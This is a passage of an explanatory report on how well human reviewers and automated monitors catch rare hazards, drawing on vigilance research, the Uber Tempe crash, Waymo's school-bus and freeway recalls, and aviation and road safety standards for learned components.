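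0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The review is still worthwhile, because it leaves only 46 of the 920 false alarms and raises precision from 8% to 61%. But it also lowers recall, and pilots who see only alarms can never raise recall above 80%, because they never see the 20 hazards the detector missed. If two pilots checked each alarm independently and the airline acted when either saw a hazard, they would recognise 99% of the hazards that triggered an alarm, and overall recall would be 79%.

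The FAA's reviewers, who dismissed all 874 automated encounter reports from the Washington area, may have lost a good deal at this step.

To recover misses, the pilots would have to examine every flight without knowing which ones the detector had flagged. The airline would then miss a hazard only if both the detector and the pilots missed it:

1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98

Reviewing a million flights at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 50 people. If the pilots still wrongly flagged 5% of safe flights, they would produce about 50,000 false alarms. The 98% figure also assumes that the pilots' misses are unrelated to the detector's.

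Watching everything is more practical in a single vehicle, where a driver can look at the road while the monitor checks the camera. Whether this comes close to 98% depends on how well people can keep noticing very rare events.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects on a noisy background, a rough imitation of a baggage X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

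Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that volunteers got into the habit of pressing "absent" and noticed the target just after pressing the key. When their volunteers could correct the last answer, they missed far fewer rare targets. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with more realistic images of bags, volunteers often missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Mistaken key presses therefore explain part of the effect in simple tasks, and less of it in tasks that resemble real screening.

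In the most convincing replication, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%.

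In a 2007 series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but were more reluctant to answer "yes". This is equivalent to raising a monitor's threshold. It is sensible if the aim is to make few mistakes overall, because nearly every "yes" would be wrong, but not when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

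A reviewer's recall therefore isn't a fixed number like the 90% in the example, because it depends on how many of the alarms are real. About 8% of the airline's alarms are real at the middle threshold, and just under 1% at the low one. If the pilots missed rare hazards at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured for similar proportions, the results would be:

- At the middle threshold, the pilots would find 84% of 80 hazards, or about 67.
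- At the low threshold, they would find 70% of 95 hazards, also about 67.

The airline would review ten times as many alarms, which would take 833 hours instead of 83, and would find no more hazards. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the laboratory figures apply to flight records. Still, it suggests that an airline should measure its reviewers' recall before it lowers a threshold to catch more hazards.

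Reviewing every flight would be harder still, because only one in 10,000 contains a hazard. If the pilots missed 30% of the hazards, the combined recall would be 94%, but they would probably miss more than 30%. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches in a phone game about baggage screening and found that the detection rate fell as items became rarer and was very low for the rarest.

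### Watching a machine that is usually right

People also get worse at watching the longer they do it. Norman Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

People also stop checking a machine when it is reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers had to catch any engine fault that the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, about 82% when its reliability kept changing, and nearly all of them when they had no other task.

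If a person catches a third of what a monitor with 80% recall misses, their combined recall is about 87%, well short of 98%. The experiment also suggests that workload matters a great deal, since people with no other task monitored the engines well, at least for the length of the experiment.

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy told an NTSB meeting in March 2026 that decades of research had found people poorly suited to monitoring automation. She cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the traffic themselves, especially when traffic was heavy. She also described a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT of drivers whose cars check that they are paying attention. The drivers learned the sequence of warnings and did other things between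 them.

The meeting concerned two fatal crashes in early 2024, in which Ford cars with hands-free driving hit stationary vehicles. The NTSB (2026) found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system just before either crash. In San Antonio, the driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. In Philadelphia, the NTSB included over-reliance on the system among the causes, but the driver had also been drinking and was speeding through a work zone. Ford's cars monitored their drivers, but the NTSB found that this "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement" (quoted in Collision Repair Mag).

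### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's full report, the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, and relied on the operator instead. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was inactive because it switched off during automated driving.

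The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

At the car's earlier speed of 45 miles per hour, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds who brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 59 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 2.9 seconds at that speed. So 5.6 seconds was long enough for a driver watching the road. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the 1.2 seconds left when the software recognized the danger was shorter than the reaction time alone, so the operator could help only by watching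 the road independently of the software.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blames Uber for poor oversight and for lacking an adequate way to deal with complacency. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had removed the second operator from its test cars. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. These remedies are more promising than a reminder to pay attention, because they change the task and check whether the operator is doing it.

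### Distrust after false alarms

People may ignore real alarms from a monitor that raises too many false ones. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. For most volunteers, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were real. If a driver did the same with a monitor that had 80% recall and 8% precision, the driver would respond to alarms for only about 6% of hazards.

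Evidence from working air traffic controllers is more encouraging. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft coming too close. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored the true ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

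The two results are compatible because the controllers had radar and knew their traffic, so they could judge each alert, while Bliss and colleagues' volunteers had little to go on besides the alarm's track record. A driver watching the road when the alarm sounds can judge it more as the controllers did, but one reading a message is closer to the volunteers' position. The controllers' alerts were also right about half the time, so the study does not show that people would tolerate a monitor that is wrong 92% of the time. An analyst whose whole job is to check alarms should be less prone to ignoring them, though probably still slow to answer "yes".

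### Measuring reviewers with planted images

Airport security can measure how much its reviewers miss. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener must press a button on seeing a threat, and the software then reveals that it was artificial. If the screener clears the bag, the software reports the miss.

An airline could do the same with its review pilots by mixing 50 known hazardous flights into the 1,000 alarms. If a pilot recognised 45 of them, the pilot's estimated recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The airline would have to choose flights the pilot had not seen and include some that looked harmless at first.

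As with planted faults for monitors, the result covers only the kinds of hazard that somebody thought to plant. With people, planting hazards also changes how the reviewers behave, because it makes hazards less rare. The 50 extra flights would raise the share of real hazards among the alarms from 8% to about 12%. If the airline planted many more for a one-off test, its pilots would probably score better than they do in ordinary work, as the radiologists did when half of the cases had cancer. The airline should either plant hazards sparingly or keep planting them at the same rate all year.

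The second option may also improve the reviewers' work. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers were readier to report rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. In 2013, Wolfe, David Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who also missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare and did better after such a burst. The experiment did not show how long the improvement would last at a checkpoint.

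Testing how a car's driver responds to a pedestrian requires a simulator or a test track, because nobody can put a real pedestrian in front of the car for a test. Remote assistance is easier to test, because a company can replay old requests whose correct answers it knows.

### Remote assistance, staffing and delay

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles how their remote assistants work. All seven refused to disclose how often the assistants help their vehicles, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

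*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February, for 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles. The assistants answer requests and do not watch vehicles continuously. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of assistants, so the current ratio is unknown.

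These figures give little indication of how much the vehicles depend on people. If seventy assistants are on duty at any time, they work a combined 11,760 hours a week. At 30 seconds per request, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, but they could also spend most of their time waiting.

Most of the companies did disclose how long a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant:

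| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Waymo | Median of 150 for US centres and 250 for those abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to assistant, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | At worst 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey regards the variation as a safety concern and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters for Tesla, whose assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, but it matters less when the assistant only gives advice. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, but the person then needs far longer to understand the scene and reply. In a letter to the senator, published with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Waymo put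 the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds" and added that the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before anyone answers. For a vehicle already waiting safely, the quality of the answer matters much more than a tenth of a second of delay.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which the answer was wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

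Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

In the Austin incident, the software acted correctly and sent the right question to a person, whose answer made the outcome worse. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office reasonably says that the incident casts doubt on this. A vehicle can use its sensors to check whether a suggested path is clear, but it has no similar way to check the answer to a question it sent because it could not settle the question itself.

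Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car moved. The camera view may have been poor, or the cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive. The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw.

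In any case, the car should not have treated the answer as certain. In an invented example, the car's software gives a 90% probability that the bus's signals are active. Assistants wrongly answer "No" to 2% of active buses and correctly answer "No" to 98% of inactive ones. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

If wrongly passing a bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when this probability is below about 0.1%. A second "No" from an independent assistant would reduce the probability to 0.4%, which is still too high, so the car should wait until the bus drives away or the stop arms fold in. One assistant's "No" would be enough only if the car had already estimated that the signals were almost certainly off.

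The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in April 2026 and gave no probable cause. Phil Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, which means 2027 at the earliest. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case in Austin on 25 March. NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's safety recall over school buses fixed the fault, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

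One wrong answer is not enough to estimate the error rate of remote assistants. Waymo says in its letter that it measures assistants' correctness and handling time and retrains those who make mistakes, so it has the data to estimate this rate, but the letter does not include it. It would also be useful to know whether measuring handling time encourages assistants to answer quickly when they are unsure.

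### Where people add most

People are most useful when a situation needs knowledge that the software lacks. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. At the airline that Oehling and Barry studied, the software could show only that the full circles on final approach were unusual, and pilots had to recognise that they were dangerous.

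People also produce the labels that later software learns from, through active learning on flight records or remote assistance. Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote to Markey that it can turn plans reviewed by its assistants into training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. These shares don't show how far the total number of requests has fallen. Training on human answers also carries over their mistakes, so a company that used the Austin "No" without checking it would teach its cars to pass school buses.

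People need enough time and a manageable workload to make these contributions. May Mobility gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's assistants, who support driverless lorries, work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Mackworth's volunteers got noticeably worse at watching a dial within half an hour, though answering occasional requests is less monotonous. Even a well-rested team can be overwhelmed if many vehicles need help at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion.

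Reviewers also need information from beyond the monitor. An analyst who sees only the readings that set off an alarm can judge the alarm but is unlikely to notice what it left out. The full recording, the weather and the crew's report make that easier. A remote assistant needs views from several cameras, preferably with the last few seconds of video, and a way to answer "not sure".

The vehicle then needs a safe way to act on that answer, or to proceed without one. Interiano writes that if an assistant does not respond, an Aurora lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. For the Waymo car in Austin, the safe default was to stay where it was, which would have delayed it by perhaps a minute. Staying put can be a poor default in the middle of a junction, where a stationary car blocks traffic and may become a hazard.

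## What regulators accept as evidence before and after deployment

A company that runs driverless vehicles has to show that its monitors, safe stops and remote assistants are good enough in combination. In Europe, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect, though California also requires a permit for driverless operation. Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs in advance. A common way to organise the evidence is an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

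### A short assurance case for a shuttle

A hypothetical company wants to run 20 driverless shuttles through a town, each for 50 hours a week. A learned monitor checks each shuttle's camera images and stops the shuttle when glare, spray or dirt could hide an obstacle.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A dangerous loss of vision goes unhandled at most once in 1,600 hours |
| Context | One route, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h, with one version of the software. An alarm counts only if it leaves time to stop |
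| Evidence for recall | The team staged 60 losses of vision on a test track, each of which blinded the shuttle's obstacle detector. The monitor flagged all 60 in time |
| Evidence for independence | A separate computer that does not use the camera controls the safe stop. It stopped the shuttle in all 60 tests |
| Plan for finding misses | Staff review a random sample of drives without alarms, compare camera and laser records, and collect reports from passengers and the town's road staff |

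The figure of 1,600 hours comes from two measurements. In 6,000 hours of test drives, safety drivers noted 60 dangerous losses of vision, so at 95% confidence these happen no more than once in 80 hours. Catching all 60 staged hazards puts the miss rate below 5%, also at 95% confidence. Together, these limits imply no more than one missed hazard in 1,600 hours, with 90% confidence because the two 5% chances of error add up. Most unhandled hazards would end harmlessly because the road ahead is usually clear, so a full case would also need to estimate how often such hazards lead to injuries.

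The weakest assumption is that the 60 staged hazards resemble the ones on the route. The team could not test on the hazards from its drives because it had used them to train the monitor. If a fifth of the hazards in service are unlike any that were staged, and the monitor misses them all, its miss rate could be up to 24%. A hazard could then go unhandled every 333 hours, almost five times as often as claimed.

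The plan for finding misses should therefore set a number of misses that would count as strong evidence against the claim. The fleet drives 8,000 hours in eight weeks, so at the claimed limit it would have five misses on average. If the staff notice half of them, they would find two or three on average. The company could agree to suspend the service if the staff find more than five, which at the claimed limit would happen by chance in about 4% of eight-week periods. If the miss rate were 24%, the staff would find 12 on average, and the company would suspend the service 98% of the time. These figures assume that the staff notice half of the misses, which the company would have to check with planted ones.

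### What EASA asks of learned components

EASA published Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper in March 2024. It covers machine learning that assists a person (Level 1) or works with one (Level 2), and leaves more advanced automation (Level 3) for later. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply the paper's objectives to individual certification projects. The agency describes these objectives as usable but not definitive, and following them does not guarantee approval.

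Several objectives concern monitoring. The system should check whether the range and distribution of its input values are within the ODD, and alert the crew if they are not. It should also check its outputs and confidence. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues put on their runway camera perform similar functions. Before approval, the applicant should decide what data to record in service and which measures and thresholds would show that a design assumption no longer holds.

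These objectives do not set a minimum recall. The runway monitors caught fewer than half of the network's errors, but an applicant could arguably use them to provide most of the listed functions. The applicant must still show in the safety assessment that the whole system is safe enough, and a low recall should count against it there. If the evidence about a network remains incomplete, EASA allows for an extra layer of protection, such as a real-time check on the network's output with a conventional backup, similar to the architecture in ASTM's F3269.

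EASA also expects training and test data to be complete and representative, which is the weak point in the shuttle example. The agency paid Airbus Protect, the French test laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find out how an applicant could demonstrate this. *MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The team tested methods on aviation tasks, including detecting damage on aircraft and collision avoidance for drones. None could isolate the effect of even some of these factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts, but the team still found them useful for organising an assessment. The team recommends using the ODD to specify in advance what data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find gaps.

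In November 2025, EASA made its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which builds on the Concept Paper. Industry is meant to supply much of the detail. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an American one, are writing a joint standard on developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard was still a draft when EASA made its proposal, so applicants could not yet simply certify to it.

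### What the road standards ask about unknown hazards

The rules for road vehicles are more explicit about hazards that nobody has thought of.

| Document | Unknown hazards | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | Watch for new hazards in the field and reassess the design |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Show that data and tests cover the conditions in which an AI component has to work | Check that the safety argument remains valid as conditions and software change |
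| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Explain in the safety case how the company finds and handles surprises | Track indicators that would show a claim in the case to be false |
| UN draft regulation on automated driving (2026) | Submit a safety case and safety management system to an audit, together with tests | Report serious events and regular safety data to the authority |

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera network that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun. It divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Engineers can redesign the system to handle a known hazard, but they first have to find an unknown one by driving, simulating and analysing. At some point they stop and argue that the remaining hazards are acceptably rare.

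A statistical method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing can help with that argument. If a team has recorded n hazards, and f of them were the only one of their kind, then

chance that the next hazard is of a new kind ≈ f / n

If 12 of the shuttle team's 60 recorded hazards were one-offs, the chance is 12/60, or a fifth, which is the share assumed above. The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts hazards into kinds, and it leaves out any kind that the safety drivers can't notice. It also assumes that the next hazard comes from the same mix as before, so it would not account for a change in season.

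ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar thinking to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. UL 4600, whose development Koopman led, lets a company choose its own tests and other evidence if it can defend them to an independent assessor, but the company must attach safety performance indicators to its claims. For example, if the claim is that a car always stays stopped for a school bus with active signals, the indicator could be the number of times a car started moving too early. A count above the agreed limit shows that the claim is wrong, even if no one was hurt.

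These three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The UN's rules bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157 already covers automated lane keeping, and the broader draft, which a UN working party agreed in January 2026, covers automated driving in general. The main practical difference is that the UN's rules require manufacturers to report to an authority, while a company following only the voluntary documents could monitor its vehicles and keep the results to itself.

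### Failure targets or arguments from design

A numerical target is useful because a company can clearly fail to meet it. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that vehicles meet this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving 100 hours a week, would take 100 weeks to accumulate those hours. A large company could do this, but only after deployment, and a software update during that time would weaken the result.

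Those who prefer to rely on process and design point out that aircraft designers apply the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours to parts that wear out, but not to mistakes in software. Instead, a standard called DO-178C requires them to specify, review and test software more rigorously when the consequences of a failure are more serious. This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's finding that it is impossible to test software to the billion-hour level. Airliners also have an excellent safety record, but they achieved it with conventional software. Reviewing how a learned monitor was developed gives less assurance, because there is no exact specification to check it against.

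A safety argument without numbers can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that destroyed XV230.

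An average can also hide a specific problem. Rivers reports Waymo's statement that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, they would easily meet a target based on the average driver, and society has good reason to want more of them. But the same cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and a low crash rate on ordinary streets is very weak evidence of how safe a child is when getting off a bus.

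Regulators should probably use both measured miss rates and arguments from design. Where hazards are frequent enough to count, regulators should ask for a miss rate with a confidence interval and an exact definition of the hazard. Where hazards are too rare, the company has to argue from design before deployment and should commit to a limit on misses, like the shuttle company's limit of five in eight weeks. This limit only works if somebody counts the misses reliably.

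### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo's safety recalls are a useful test of evidence collected in service. The faults were in the driving system, not in a separate monitor, but the company still had to show that a rare event had stopped happening. Its school bus filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives most of the early dates in that case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys new software across most of its fleet |
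| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus and drives on before the bus has folded in its stop arm |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a safety recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

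The software has a feature that keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the filing, this feature had not caused the problem until the new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. A change elsewhere in the software made an older feature dangerous, much as retraining a controller can undermine an unchanged monitor. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

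NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the software fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This shows that the cars went on passing school buses, but the fix may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer. If 20 incidents had happened in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 36 school weeks afterwards, most would have come later, but the weekly rate would have fallen by two thirds. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA withheld the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that summarises the agency's filing.

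In a letter dated 20 November 2025, Austin's school district listed 19 school bus incidents involving Waymo cars, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about the letter. Five of the incidents happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so the cars involved may not have had it yet.

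School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, five more than eight weeks earlier. About three of those weeks were holidays. Without any fix, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average in five school weeks, with a 24% chance of five or fewer. The January count therefore proves that the problem persisted, but it can't show whether the fix had reduced it.

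Waymo filed its safety recall 23 days after it finished installing the fix. Even if no car had illegally passed a school bus in Austin during those three school weeks, that would show only that the rate there was now below one a week. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%, to 0.15 a week, would take 20 school weeks without a violation. Waymo was right not to wait that long before installing the fix, which it had validated first. But the filing showed only that the cars had new software, so it would have been premature to treat it as proof that the hazard was gone.

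Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same reply. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so receiving no citations would support a fall of at least 90% in the violation rate if every violation in Austin led to a citation, or about 80% if only half did. The reply is compatible with NHTSA's statement, since the later incidents could have been concentrated in the winter. However, a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and pursues it, and the car that drove on too early on 22 September never received one.

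The January incident also shows that fixing one cause may not remove the hazard. The car had stopped and waited until a person gave it the wrong answer, so the courtesy feature was probably not the cause. Waymo could have repaired that feature perfectly and its cars could still have passed school buses illegally. An indicator that counts every illegal pass would include such incidents, but a test of the repaired feature would not.

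### Cameras on the buses

Waymo and NHTSA each found incidents that the other might have missed. Waymo's field monitoring identified the event on 22 September, three days before the first citation. NHTSA opened its investigation after media reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA noted at the time that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, which was too much for anyone to search by hand for similar cases.

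The most useful outside source was the stop-arm cameras that Austin's school buses carried for a different purpose. According to the NTSB, these cameras record vehicles that fail to stop, or to stay stopped, while the arms are out. If a Waymo car fails to recognise a bus, its own records may contain no sign of a problem, but the bus's camera will still record the car driving past because it doesn't depend on Waymo's software.

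The bus camera does not use the car's data, so the district's list can be used to estimate how many incidents Waymo misses. If Waymo's monitoring had found 15 of the 19 violations on that list, for example, its recall on these events would be about 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 94%. Waymo and the district could make this comparison with their real lists, and NHTSA could require it. Because the two sources are independent, capture-recapture suits this case better than it suits two detectors run on the same flight records.

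The bus cameras record only one kind of hazard, and only some buses have them. Most hazards are not independently recorded in this way. In its investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings, for example, NHTSA depends heavily on the company's own data, because no roadside camera records when glare has blinded a car's sensors.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with construction zones followed a similar course, with more severe consequences. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

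According to the filing, this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and all the vehicles had the update by 29 June.

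Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. One car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (see also CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country and filed another safety recall on 19 November.

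Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the remedy for that safety recall was still unfinished when the recall was announced. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. On the same day, it filed a separate safety recall over police directing traffic by hand, after a crash in which something briefly blocked a car's view of the officer whose directions it had been following. Waymo had finished the update for that fault on 6 November.

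Reports differ on how many vehicles the November filings covered. Rivers gives 4,488, including both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. That report may have repeated the figure from the June filing, which was also 3,871 and covered only the fifth generation.

The incidents came in clusters, which makes it harder to show that a fix worked. The 13 cars in the June filing entered construction zones on only three days, probably because several cars encountered the same closure. These entries are closer to three independent failures than to 13. A month with few incidents may likewise mean only that the cars encountered few difficult closures. Fleet growth, new routes and later software updates could also have contributed to the incidents in the autumn.

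California was able to ban the cars from freeways without estimating how often the software fails, because the ban removes the hazard. The ban also makes trips slower and gives up any safety benefit the cars bring on freeways. Lifting it is a harder decision because that requires evidence that the next fix works. Staged closures could provide some of this evidence. If the cars handled 299 independent staged closures without an error, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1% of closures of that kind.

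Road agencies know where they have planned closures. Once Waymo's cars return, the company could match the agencies' schedules with the cars' routes and count every planned closure the cars approach, including those the software does not recognise. The schedules would not include rolling roadblocks by the police, so the police would have to keep a list of those.
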